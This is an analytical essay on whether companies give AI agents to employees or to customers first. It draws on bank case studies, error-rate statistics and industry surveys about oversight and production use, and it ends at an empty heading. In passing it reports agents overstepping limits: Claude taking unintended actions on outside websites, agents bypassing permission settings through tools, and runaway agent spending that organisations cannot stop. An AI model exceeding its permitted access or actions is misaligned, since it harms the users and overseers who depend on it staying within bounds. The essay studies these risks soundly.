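Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, provides the clearest published case of a planned move from employees to customers. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (6 November 2025) reported that the bank's staff were testing a financial assistant due to go to customers in 2026. When a user asks about a payment, the assistant can break the request into steps, plan them and carry out the transaction.

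Lloyds planned to launch the assistant to customers in early 2026, according to FStech's *Lloyds pilots agentic AI assistant for mobile customers*. It would start with spending, savings and investments. Financial Reporter's *Lloyds Banking Group launches AI-powered financial assistant* reported that the bank then planned to extend it to its full range of products, including mortgages and protection, in 2026 and beyond. Lloyds was therefore introducing the assistant to employees before customers, and for everyday spending before mortgages.

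Human backup, one of the arguments for giving agents to employees first, would also be available to customers after the launch. According to FF News, the bank's assistant would be able to refer them to "expert colleagues" when needed. This is slower and more expensive than an employee asking the engineer at the next desk.

The Lloyds example only partly supports Docker's account. The bank designed the assistant for customers from the beginning and used employees as stand-ins, rather than building a tool for its staff, finding that it worked and then deciding to sell it. The reports also describe the customer launch as a plan, so they cover the employee stage but not what the bank learned from it or changed as a result.

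A trial with 7,000 people is large enough to find common faults, but it is much less useful for ruling out rare ones. If n independent attempts produce no serious mistake, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of such mistakes is approximately 3/n. If each of the 7,000 employees made one request and none led to a serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 3/7,000, or about one in 2,300. At that rate, a million customer requests would lead to about 430 serious mistakes.

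More requests per employee would lower that limit, and the bank's testers may well have made many. But the calculation also assumes that employees make the same kinds of requests as customers. Bank staff probably know the products' names and word their questions more clearly than most customers would. They also have little reason to try to trick their employer's assistant into doing something it shouldn't, whereas a few customers will certainly try.

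### Learning without an employee stage

A company can also find an agent's faults before customers do by testing it on simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper about customer-service agents, compares three ways to decide whether a new version is safe to release. Engineers can write test cases by hand, but these cover only the situations that somebody thought of. They can run a live A/B test, which measures real results but exposes some customers to any faults in the new version. Or they can test the agent with simulated customers and simulated tool responses, which can reveal before release the failures that develop over several turns of a conversation.

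A trial with employees is not among the three, although it would fit between the last two. Engineers can make simulated customers as numerous, confused or dishonest as they like, which is difficult to arrange with staff. But simulated customers are only as realistic as the software that generates them, and a real employee may do something that nobody thought to simulate. A company that can afford both would probably do best to run the simulation first, so that employees encounter only the faults that remain.

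A company can also have people review an agent's decisions without first giving the agent to employees. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* advises companies to define which decisions a person must review in advance, which a person can review afterwards and which the agent can make alone. For example, a bank could let its agent explain a fee to a customer without review but require a person to approve a large transfer. The bank would have to pay people to do this, however. Employees who use an internal agent do much of this checking as part of their ordinary work, which is a good practical reason to start with them even if the agent never reaches a customer.

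## The case for narrow agents that serve customers

Employees check an internal agent's answers as part of their ordinary work, and a company that releases an agent straight to customers loses this check. The argument for doing so is that the company can instead limit the agent to handling one kind of request, following a written procedure and passing everything else to a person. Test results from 2026 show that such agents can work well, but surveys are much less clear about how common they are.

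### Why customer requests suit an agent

Customers ask the same questions repeatedly. At Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, "Where is my card?" is among the most common requests. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles little besides this request. Nubank's support department already had standard procedures for its human staff, so the engineers could turn those into ordered steps for the agent. An employee who asks a general assistant to analyse a new market has no comparable procedure to give it.

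High volume also makes results easier to measure. Nubank releases each new version of an agent to 1% to 5% of customers and tracks satisfaction, errors and transfers to staff before expanding the release. It tested ten variants of the card agent on real customers, and few internal tools have enough users for a test like that.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) reports a particularly large test at the technology company T-Tech. The test compared an agent that answers questions about a referral programme with the company's older scripted bot, in about 17,500 conversations each. The share of conversations closed without a human operator was 63.3% with the bot and 80.8% with the agent, and the 95% interval for the increase was 16.4 to 18.8 percentage points. With only 200 conversations per group, the margin would have been roughly nine points either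 way, which is small enough to detect an increase of this size but not the smaller improvements that most new versions bring.

A startup that sells agents earns no revenue from one that only its own employees use, which probably helps explain why 15 of the 20 Pan interview cases serve outside users. Reid and colleagues think startups may be the first to find uses for highly autonomous agents, because startups can accept more risk. But most of the agent startups they know of supply tightly scoped ones.

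Nubank has published results for five narrow agents. The bank measures satisfaction by asking customers after a conversation whether they would recommend the service, then subtracting the percentage of detractors from the percentage of promoters. Its self-service rate is the share of customers who finish without help from a person. All figures are in percentage points:

| Nubank agent | Satisfaction compared with human experts | Gain in satisfaction | Gain in self-service |
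|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | −1.1 | +38.3 | +4.8 |
| Product explainer | −6.2 | +12.3 | −1.5 |
| Credit limit | −7.1 | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Card delivery | −10 | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | −23.6 | +40 | +2.9 |

The card-delivery gains look so large partly because the first version could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to a person. The comparison with human experts also favors the agents, since the experts receive the cases that the agents give up on. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can raise satisfaction simply by passing difficult or frustrated customers to staff.

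Still, *Screen Before You Serve*, from November 2026, reports an improvement to the card-management agent, which has the highest volume of any Nubank chat-support agent in Brazil. Engineers tried 29 configurations of models with downloadable weights on simulated customers, then tested the chosen one on real customers. The self-service rate rose by another 8.82 points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

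### From the customer's question to a handover

Suppose a bank customer writes that a new card hasn't arrived and asks for a refund of the delivery fee. The bank's system might deal with the message in five stages.

First, a router identifies what the message is about and sends it to a specialist agent for card deliveries. According to Reid and colleagues, this is usually a single handoff rather than a discussion between agents. The specialist receives the whole original message, so little information can get lost.

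The specialist then follows its procedure. At Nubank, the card agent looks up the tracking data, compares it with the expected delivery time and asks questions that depend on the type of address, such as whether the building has a concierge. If none of this solves the problem, it offers a new card.

At each step the agent can use only the tools that engineers have given it. The Nubank card agent has three, which retrieve the customer's profile, check the delivery and reissue the card. Even a persuasive customer can't get the agent to make a transfer or raise a credit limit, because it has no tool for either. When a task always needs the same two lookups in the same order, the engineers combine them into one tool so that the model can't get the order wrong. They also design each tool so that an accidental repeat does no harm, because a repeat could otherwise mean posting a second card.

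The answer to the question about the fee needs a source. The kind of agent Reid and colleagues describe searches a set of approved documents, bases its answer on what it finds, and refuses to answer if it finds nothing relevant. T-Tech's agent searches 12 files and checks its draft against the evidence and the company's rules before replying.

Finally, the agent hands over whatever it can't resolve. Nubank's agents transfer the conversation when a situation falls outside their routines, they can't retrieve the data they need, or they have little confidence in an answer. The person who takes over sees the earlier conversation, so the customer doesn't have to start again. Customers can often start a handover too. In *State of Service* (2026), a survey by Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents, 77% of companies with customer-facing AI said customers could ask for a person at any point.

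Pan and colleagues found similar limits in 2025. External systems had particularly restricted workflows, with fixed sequences of actions, searches confined to chosen document stores and mandatory human approval at critical steps. Some also had very long prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Of the 33 deployed agents in the survey, about half had prompts of under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and four had prompts of more than 10,000. Judging from the interviews, the long prompts typically belong to agents for outside clients and grow as teams add guardrails, exceptions and policies.

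Some companies no longer require approval for actions. Nubank chose to let its card agent reissue cards without human involvement, because reissuing a card was the most common way to resolve a complaint. The bank is more careful with credit and debt, where its agents make no irrevocable decisions by themselves.

### How well the limits work

A written procedure covers less of the job than it seems to. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in replies by T-Tech's human operators and could verify only 74.8% of them against the agent's documents and records. The other claims weren't necessarily wrong, since the operators often relied on customer records that the agent couldn't see or on unwritten rules. An agent trained simply to imitate the operators would have learned to state facts it couldn't check.

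Access to the right documents doesn't stop a model from making things up, either. Stoianov and colleagues tested several models on 500 conversations that the old bot had failed to handle. An automated judge flagged 68.6% of the text answers from a small model, before further training, for unsupported statements or broken rules, although it had the same tools and documents as the final agent. Further training lowered that rate to 8.6%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 17.5%, and giving it the entire knowledge base lowered that only to 17.1%. These were difficult cases, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably lower. Still, much of the improvement clearly came from the model and not from the restrictions around it.

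Results from live use are better. Professional assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the T-Tech agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the scripted bot's, which suggests that a fixed script may not be the safest design. The new agent chooses its own next step in a loop. It is limited mainly by its seven tools, which can only read data, and by the four outcomes it may return (answer, ask for clarification, hand over, or recognise that the customer wants to leave).

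The assessors also found critical errors in 0.7% of a separate sample of 722 conversation segments, or about five segments, which was below the 5% limit T-Tech had set. High volume gives a company plenty of evidence about its agent, but if the same rate applied to all the agent's conversations in the test, there would have been more than 120 critical errors in eight days.

Other deployments have similar error rates. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and Qiu (2026) describe a customer-service system that ties its answers to retrieved evidence. Reviewers judged 89.5% of its sessions accurate, up from 79.0% for the system it replaced, so roughly one in ten still contained a problem. Handovers can also fail. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. In tests, it recognised more than 90% of the cases that needed a handover,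 but it could still miss nearly one in ten.

A narrow agent can also do more damage than its limited task suggests. Nubank's tool for reissuing cards can send a card to a new address, which helps a customer who has moved but would also help a thief who had got into the customer's account.

### Voice agents have about a second

Agents that speak to customers have much less time for checking. People normally leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds between one speaker and the next, according to *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, which recommends that voice agents start speaking in under a second. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) warns that callers interrupt or lose interest when replies are slow, and breaks the delay into parts:

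**delay = detecting that the caller has finished + transcribing the words + the model's first output + generating speech + playing it**

*HEART* allows 150 to 300 milliseconds for the first two parts, about 500 for the model and 100 to 200 for generating speech, which already adds up to 0.75 to 1 second. An agent that searches documents, drafts an answer and then checks it needs at least three calls to the model. At half a second each, those calls alone would take 1.5 seconds, and longer in practice, because the model has to finish the draft before it can check it.

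Real systems are slower still. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compared three voice systems and measured median delays of 2.4, 2.6 and 3.1 seconds, not counting the delay a telephone network adds. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, counts a reply as late from 2.75 seconds, or from 4 seconds if the agent used a tool. By the 2.75-second threshold, the two faster medians would be only just on time and the third would be late.

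The two voice-agent teams in the Pan interviews were continuously working to make their agents faster. As a shortcut, one interviewed team built a database of common requests with the right actions for each. When a similar request arrives, the software can use the stored actions, so the model doesn't have to work them out again. The shortcut depends on customers making similar requests, so it suits a narrow agent very well but would be little use to one that has to handle whatever an employee asks.

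### What people build agents for

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* gives the best-known evidence that companies favour customer-facing agents. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, received 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025 and let each respondent choose one primary use. Customer service came first with 26.5%, ahead of research and data analysis with 24.4% and internal workflow automation with 18%. If everyone answered the question, the 8.5-point gap between customer service and internal automation has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

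How LangChain divided the categories matters more. Research and data analysis is mostly work that employees do, although some agents in this category may be products for clients. Adding this category to internal automation gives 42.4%, well ahead of customer service. Customer service can therefore be the most common single use even if most agents serve employees.

The order also changes in companies with more than 10,000 employees, where internal productivity leads customer service by 26.8% to 24.7%. LangChain suggests that large companies may concentrate on their own teams first. But these companies supplied only 9% of the responses, or roughly 120 people, so the gap amounts to about three people. With a margin of error of around 13 points, the figures are no real evidence that large companies differ. The full sample leans towards small firms and the technology industry, since almost half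 the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 100 people and 63% worked in technology.

### Customer service without the customer

The "customer service" answer in LangChain's survey doesn't specify who uses the agent. Respondents could reasonably choose it whether their agent drafts replies for support staff or talks to customers directly. One of the Pan interview cases, for example, helps sales staff with customer care. About 355 of LangChain's respondents chose customer service. If 57 of them, or 16%, had agents that only assist staff, counting those agents as internal would produce a tie between customer service and internal automation.

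That share is quite plausible. Salesforce surveyed 3,075 service professionals in March and April 2026 and found that 77% of companies with agents used them both for customers and for internal service work, such as sorting incoming cases and finding information for staff. When AI was involved in resolving a case, it worked autonomously 40% of the time. These are a vendor's figures, but they suggest that people still help resolve most cases that involve AI.

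According to the Pan interviews, experts typically check the output of the external agents too. These agents are external products, but their success is weak evidence that an agent could safely deal with the public.

The objection doesn't apply to the Nubank and T-Tech results. Both companies measured how often customers finished without help from a person, which an agent that only drafts replies for staff could not improve. Large numbers of customers therefore do use narrow agents directly, but we can't tell from LangChain's survey how many of the agents in its largest category serve customers this way.

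### Companies that do both

Surveys that let people name several uses give a better picture, though most come from vendors. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) covers 919 senior leaders at large organisations, surveyed in November and December 2025. About half said they used agents both internally and externally, while 33% currently emphasised internal uses. IT operations was the most common use at 70%, compared with 47% for customer service. Dynatrace sells software for monitoring IT systems and chose people responsible for AI projects, many of them in engineering, so the high figure for IT operations isn't surprising.

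Adobe's *2026 AI and Digital Trends in Content Creation and Management* (2026) appears to show an even closer balance: 69% chose helping employees with research and 64% chose routine customer service, while 59% chose managing internal workflows and 53% chose representing the brand to customers. The question asked which capabilities people thought their organisation would have within the next 18 months, so the chart's description of these as the "top use cases for AI agents" is misleading. Adobe ran the survey in October and November 2025, so the answers are forecasts for roughly spring 2027.

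Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, based on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, also from late 2025, points towards internal work. Outside software engineering, it lists data analysis and report generation (60%) and internal process automation (48%) among the uses with the greatest impact. However, the uses with the greatest impact may not be the most common, and technical leaders may know more about their own reports than about customer service.

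More recent figures don't settle the balance between internal use and customer service. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reported in August that about two in ten organisations were scaling coding agents, meaning that use had spread beyond experiments and pilots. Among larger companies, the share was 31%. Coding agents are mainly tools for employees, so internal use is evidently substantial, whatever the level of use in customer service.

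The same month, Talkdesk, which sells customer-service software, announced that 98% of organisations used AI somewhere in their dealings with customers. According to The Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience faster than they can make it work* (2026), only 15% combined agents with coordination across departments to resolve a customer's needs from start to finish. Talkdesk has an interest in selling that coordination, but the difficulty is real. The customer with the missing card also wanted a refund, and an agent that handles only deliveries has to leave that to somebody else.

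## The case that access and autonomy matter more than who the user is

Nubank's card agent has no tool for raising credit limits, and it would still lack one if bank staff used it instead of customers. On this view, a company should judge an agent first by its access and autonomy, and only second by who uses it.

The labels "internal" and "external" can easily mislead. An employee tool may read confidential records and change live systems, while a public agent may only answer questions from approved documents. The six agents in this table are hypothetical, because Pan and colleagues don't identify which of their interview cases have internal users:

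| User | Agent that can only read | Agent that can change things |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Answers managers' questions from personnel files | Restarts live servers and edits their settings |
| Employee of a client company | Searches the client's contracts | Posts payments to the client's accounts |
| Member of the public | Answers questions from a museum's visitor pages | Cancels and rebooks paid train tickets |

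The museum's agent is probably the safest of the six, even though it serves strangers. Only trained colleagues use the server agent, but one bad setting could shut down a service that every customer uses. Read-only access can also do harm. The personnel agent can't alter a file, but it could show a manager a colleague's medical history.

The formula for risk exposure gives another reason to put access first. Expert users mainly reduce the share of errors missed, which can't exceed 100%. If employees miss 20% of an agent's mistakes, replacing them with people who notice none makes the exposure five times as large, other things being equal. The cost of a missed error has no upper limit. A help-desk agent that only reads tickets might cost the bank £10 when it misleads somebody. If it can grant permissions on the payment system, a single mistake might cost £100,000.

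This argument isn't conclusive, because the number of tasks has no upper limit either. A public agent may handle thousands of times as many requests as an internal one, and at that volume even minor mistakes add up.

### What agents in the Pan study could read and do

According to Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential or sensitive data. That percentage is consistent with 20 of 29 answers, which would give a 95% Wilson interval of 51% to 83%. The survey option covered "non-public, confidential, or otherwise federated data", which includes harmless internal documents such as a canteen menu on a company's intranet. The share of agents that read anything whose disclosure would do real damage is therefore probably lower than 69%.

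Still, these agents relied more on private data than on public data. About 90% took in information from other systems, such as databases, while only 34.5% retrieved lasting data from public sources such as the web. The survey had no question about whether agents could change this data, so it covers only read access.

Of the 60 deployed agents, 41 (68%, interval 56% to 79%) ran for at most ten steps before they needed a user's input, including 28 (47%) that ran for at most four. The other 19 could take tens of steps or more, in some cases perhaps with no limit. Pan and colleagues write "fewer than 10" in places, but the answer option was "ten or fewer".

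When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research projects in their data, agents tended to run for longer. They conclude that teams deliberately restrict autonomy in production, and their interviews support this. But some of the low step counts may reflect short jobs. An agent that resets passwords may finish in four steps without anyone having restricted it.

The most direct test of the access-and-autonomy view would compare internal and external agents on both measures. Pan and colleagues report each result only for deployed agents as a whole, so we can't tell whether internal agents had more access or ran for longer. With only 29 answers about data and 60 about steps, such a comparison would have been unreliable anyway.

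### Limits that work for any user

The teams in the Pan interviews managed security mostly by restricting what their agents could do. Six teams limited their agents to read-only operation. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live systems, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. Three teams ran their agents in isolated or simulated environments. One team built a software layer between the agent and the production tools, so the agent could use only the functions the layer offered. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it.

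Pan and colleagues cite the fault-diagnosis agent as an example of both read-only operation and the restricted layer, so it seems to be counted twice. These measures therefore cover at most ten of the 20 cases.

The team that tried to match its agent's permissions to each user's found it difficult. The approach sounds like the neatest solution because an employee's agent should see only what the employee can see, but the agent could bypass the settings when it used tools or documents with conflicting permissions. For example, a search tool might be able to read a whole document store, including files open only to the personnel department. Whether the agent can see those files then depends on which permissions take priority, the tool's or the files'.

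A company can also give an agent more autonomy if it limits the agent's access. Only one of the 20 agents explored without a prescribed workflow. That agent moves code to new versions of Spark, a data-processing system. Its team confined it to a sandbox, where its mistakes couldn't affect anyone and software had to verify its work.

In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) similarly distinguishes limiting an agent's authority from limiting how it reasons. Lorica looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and found that agents generally worked within clear boundaries, especially where mistakes had consequences. At the American utility Duke Energy, for example, agents coordinate engineering simulations for grid planning, while engineers review the results and make the decisions.

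An engineer at the ride-hailing company Lyft told Lorica that overly scripted workflows can leave an agent unable to handle situations its developers didn't foresee. Lyft sends sensitive issues such as fraud and safety to people, but doesn't prescribe every step an agent must take. If that approach works, access should matter more than autonomy, because a company can let an agent reason at length as long as the agent can't take serious actions based on its conclusions. But Lorica warns that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

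Executives also describe their restrictions mostly in terms of tasks and supervision. In a July 2025 Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or processes outside the core business (Fortune, 2025). Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato sponsored the survey.

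The leaders in Dynatrace's survey said people verified 69% of agents' decisions. In the long term, they expected an even split between human involvement and automation in both IT and customer support, and 60% human involvement in business applications. IT agents mostly serve staff and customer support agents often serve customers, so these leaders apparently don't plan to involve people more just because the user is a customer.

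### Longer jobs without a person

The Pan figures on autonomy are from 2025, and agents can now take on much longer jobs. Reid and colleagues say agents' capabilities have risen rapidly since late 2024, particularly in software engineering. They reproduce a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing the longest tasks that agents complete with an 80% success rate. By late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

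METR measures a task's length by how long a human professional needs to complete it, not by how long the agent runs. The chart therefore shows how large a job an agent can do alone. Companies may still interrupt agents far more often than they need to.

In some deployments, agents do work for long stretches between human decisions. Lorica reports that DBS, a Singaporean bank, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. If each agent takes at least one step and nobody checks the work along the way, the chain runs for at least 70 steps, compared with the ten or fewer typical in the Pan survey.

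Reid and colleagues give several examples of employee-facing or operational agents with broad access. Microsoft's Scout uses employees' chats, email and calendars to coordinate tasks in the background, without waiting for instructions at each turn. The Australian telecoms company Telstra has tried out agents that detect a network outage and move critical applications to healthy hardware by themselves. Subscribers don't talk to these agents, but many could lose service if an agent moved the wrong application.

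Longer jobs make mistakes more likely and harder to find. Jackson and Khan, writing for Canada's Vector Institute, explain that one wrong tool call early in a chain affects every later step. In the simplest case, where each step is correct with probability *q* and nothing corrects an earlier mistake, the chance that all *n* steps are correct is *q*ⁿ. At 99% per step, that is 96% after four steps, 90% after ten and 47% after 75.

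Real agents should do better than this, because they observe their results and can correct some of their mistakes. But Jackson and Khan point out that by the time a person reviews the final output, the original mistake may be hidden under later work that looks correct. An expert employee who would easily spot a wrong number in a short answer could well miss it in a finished credit memo.

### The fall from 75% to 56%

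In the summer of 2026, companies may have become less willing to skip human review. The technology news site VentureBeat asked organisations whether they allowed certain changes to go live after automated tests alone, or were preparing to allow this within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that did either fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

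The 19-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Even if only 30 comparable people had answered in July, the fall would just exceed the usual margin of error.

The bigger problem is that the two surveys reached separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The share of respondents with the final say on buying AI rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. Plumb notes that the fall also appeared within this group, from 88% to 61%. The larger share of these buyers should have raised the August figure, because they were more willing than other respondents to do without human review. With August's mix of respondents, the July figure would have been roughly 77%, and the fall slightly larger. The groups could still have differed in other ways, such as industry or company size.

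An earlier report, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), put the share at 66% of 157 organisations. It is tempting to read 66%, 75% and 56% as a rise followed by a fall, but the 66% appears to include organisations with no autonomous agents, which the other two figures leave out. If about 12% of the 157 had none, 66% of the whole group would equal 75% of the rest, so the two figures may even come from the same answers. Comparing all respondents with all respondents gives a clearer picture:

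| Changes go live without human review | Report of 23 July | August survey |
|---|---|---|
| Already allowed in some cases | 34% | 27% |
| In preparation, within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Either | 66% | 47% |

This fall is also 19 points, and about two thirds of it is in plans to remove human review, which dropped from 33% to 20% in the August group. That drop probably isn't due to chance. Systems that already ran without review fell from 34% to 27%, a difference small enough to be chance.

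Plumb is right that the data don't establish a cause. One possible reason is that few organisations trust the tests that would replace the reviewers. In VentureBeat's July report, only 5% of organisations fully trusted automated evaluation. VentureBeat also describes the practice loosely, sometimes as agents changing code or systems and sometimes as releasing the agents themselves. In either case, the organisations that already skip review do so only for low-risk agents or changes, so they seem to decide mainly by what could go wrong.

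### AI companies and the powerful insider

AI companies are among the heaviest internal users of agents. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Claude's users there are presumably about as qualified as anyone to check its work.

Under the argument for starting with employees, this would therefore count as a fairly safe use. But some of the code presumably goes into products that customers use, and an agent used only by employees can still act outside the company. That same month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites during evaluations and internal use. The 90% figure also measures who wrote the code, not how much autonomy Claude had. The risk would be quite different if engineers had approved every line than if they had approved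 very few.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, The Next Web reported. He also wants an authorised person to always be able to stop the model mid-task.

The comparison is useful because companies don't assume that being an employee makes a finance director harmless. Reid and colleagues list several controls on staff that also work for agents. A company can give each agent only the permissions it needs, prevent any one agent from both starting and approving an important action, and keep records of what each agent did. Other controls don't carry over. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit doesn't deter an agent, and an agent's mistake can spread through a system faster than a person can intervene.

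Even Nadella's requirement that someone can stop the agent may be difficult to meet. In another VentureBeat survey, 21% of organisations couldn't stop an agent's runaway spending in real time (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). Some may be able to shut an agent down once they notice the bill, but even an agent that can only read documents and is used only by employees can run up a large bill if it runs all night.

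### Which boundary an interaction crosses

Reid and colleagues add a consideration that access and autonomy don't fully cover. In their framework, a company's control over a group of agents depends on which organisational boundaries the agents' interactions cross. They distinguish three tiers:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent and can apply any control itself.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations follow shared rules, but each governs only its own agents.
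- **Open environments:** agents deal with unknown counterparties, with no central authority, so a company has to verify whatever it can and distrust the rest.

Suppose a manufacturer builds a purchasing agent that only its own purchasing staff use. While the agent compares prices in the company's records, the manufacturer controls the whole system. If the agent starts negotiating with a supplier's agent, the manufacturer can no longer inspect or correct everything that affects the outcome. Even if it has a contract with the supplier, it can't change the permissions of the supplier's agent. The manufacturer loses this control even though the users are the same employees and the agent may have no more autonomy than before.

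The tiers describe only links between agents, so they don't show whether an employee or a customer is the riskier user. But Reid and colleagues warn that a company can misclassify a system designed for human customers. A customer may send a personal agent, such as one built with the open-source software OpenClaw, or use a browser that acts on the customer's behalf. The system then includes an agent that the company doesn't govern and may not know about.

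Employees can also bring in outside agents, but their employer can forbid it and may be able to enforce the ban. A shop has much less control over which agents its customers use. In this case, the type of user affects the risk even if the access and autonomy of the shop's own agent stay the same.

### Who can check the work, and who can accept the risk

The main objection to putting access and autonomy first is that the type of user still predicts whether anyone will check the agent's work. According to Princeton University's guidance on agent reliability, moderate reliability may be enough for coding assistants and copilots because people review their output, but reliability is a strict prerequisite for automation such as customer service or database management.

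Customer service fits the objection well, but database management doesn't, because a company's own staff usually manage its databases. In both cases, an agent may act without a review. The type of user is therefore only a proxy for whether somebody checks the work, though often a good one, since a company can pay employees to review an agent's output but can't expect customers to do it.

The proxy is also easier to apply, because a company usually knows from the start who will use an agent. Establishing the agent's access means tracing every tool, account and document it can reach, which can be difficult, as the Pan team found when it tried to match its agent's permissions to its users'. A company with hundreds of agents can reasonably use the question of who the users are to decide which agents to examine first, provided it doesn't assume that all the internal ones are safe.

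Consent is harder to explain by access and autonomy alone. A company that gives an agent to its staff can decide to risk its own money, and may have a legal or risk department to approve the decision. Members of the public have no comparable review. Reid and colleagues observe that consumers who run personal agents approve the use themselves, whether they have accepted the risk or never considered it. Someone who opens a shop's chat window to ask about a refund has probably thought about the risk even less, and may have no other way to reach the shop.

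But an agent may harm someone other than its user. A manager who asks the personnel agent a question has the employer's permission, while the colleague whose medical history appears in the answer may never have heard of the agent.

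## How many agents reach live use, and in which companies

Published estimates of the share of organisations with live agents range from 5% to 57%, although the surveys took place only a few months apart. Most of the difference comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as live use. Large companies are generally more likely than small ones to have live agents, and the gap grew in 2026. None of the main surveys or public inventories shows whether agents for employees reach production more often than agents for customers.

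### Why one survey gives 5% and another 57%

The lowest figure comes from Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), which reported that 95 of 1,837 respondents had agents live in production. Cleanlab, which sells software for checking AI output, collected the data in August 2025. It used a strict definition of production that excluded pilots and proofs of concept and required agents to work in processes that handled thousands of real interactions.

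Cleanlab counted people, not projects, so the result doesn't directly support its claim that most AI projects never reach production. Its description of its method covers only the 95 people who qualified, and it doesn't explain where it found the other 1,742. Many of them may have worked at companies that had never tried to build an agent and so had no agent project that could have failed.

Three months later, 57.3% of the respondents to LangChain's survey had agents in production, and another 30.4% were developing agents with concrete plans to deploy them. The share in production is about eleven times Cleanlab's. Adoption can't have grown that much in one autumn, and the margins of error, about one point for Cleanlab and less than three for LangChain, are too small to explain the gap. But anyone could answer LangChain's survey, and people who already had an agent were probably much more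 likely to do so. LangChain also doesn't define production alongside its results.

Both figures could be accurate for the same industry. Suppose that of 1,000 companies, 400 are working on agents, 200 have at least one live agent, and 50 have an agent that handles thousands of interactions. A survey of all the companies would find 20% with a live agent, or 5% if it used Cleanlab's stricter test. A survey of only the companies working on agents would find 50% with a live agent.

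For McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues asked 1,719 people in 97 countries, between 4 May and 8 June 2026, how far their organisations had got with agents in each business function. They defined agents as AI systems that can independently plan and carry out several steps of a workflow, and weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. Their highest stage is scaling, which is more demanding than production. An agent that a small team relies on every day is in production, but the company might reasonably describe its use of agents as a pilot.

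Even within this survey, the share scaling agents depends on whether it covers a whole company or a single function. Of the respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling agents in at least one function, compared with 22% at smaller companies. Across the whole sample, no more than 12% reported scaling agents in any single function. Companies scale agents in different functions, so the share for "at least one function" is higher than the share for IT or human resources alone.

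Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports a survey of 501 American business and IT leaders, conducted between April and June 2026. Respondents said their organisations had tested or deployed agents (42%), deployed them across more than one function (43%), or scaled up several coordinated agents across functions (15%). The shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be three levels of the same scale.

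Deloitte surveyed only organisations that were at least piloting agents, so its 15% is not a share of all organisations. If half of all organisations met that condition, the share would be 7.5%. The 15% is also a poor measure of live use, because a company with one excellent customer-service agent would be in the 42% group, along with companies that have only run a test.

The best recent source on financial services is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Agentic AI had reached the scaling stage or beyond at 23% of them, and another 29% were piloting it. Small firms are over-represented, and firms interested in AI were probably more likely to take part.

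| Source | Population | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab | 1,837 respondents, recruited by unstated means | August 2025 | Is an agent live, beyond the pilot stage? | 5% |
| Pan and colleagues | 111 people who build agents and gave a stage | July to October 2025 | Is the chosen system in production or pilot? | 77% (published as 82%) |
| LangChain | 1,340 respondents, mostly in technology | November to December 2025 | Do you have agents in production? | 57.3% |
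| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 352 financial firms | October 2025 to January 2026 | Is agentic AI scaling or beyond? | 23% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 595 respondents at companies with $1 billion or more in revenue | May to June 2026 | Are agents scaling in at least one function? | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,035 respondents at smaller companies | May to June 2026 | Are agents scaling in at least one function? | 22% |
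| Deloitte | 501 US leaders whose organisations at least pilot agents | April to June 2026 | Have you scaled coordinated agents across functions? | 15% |

The figures in the table can't be read as a trend, because each organisation asked a different question. Measuring change over time requires the same survey in two years. LangChain's figure rose six points from 51% a year earlier, which is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. But a public survey can attract different respondents each year, which may explain some of the rise.

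### Why a survey of builders can't give a success rate

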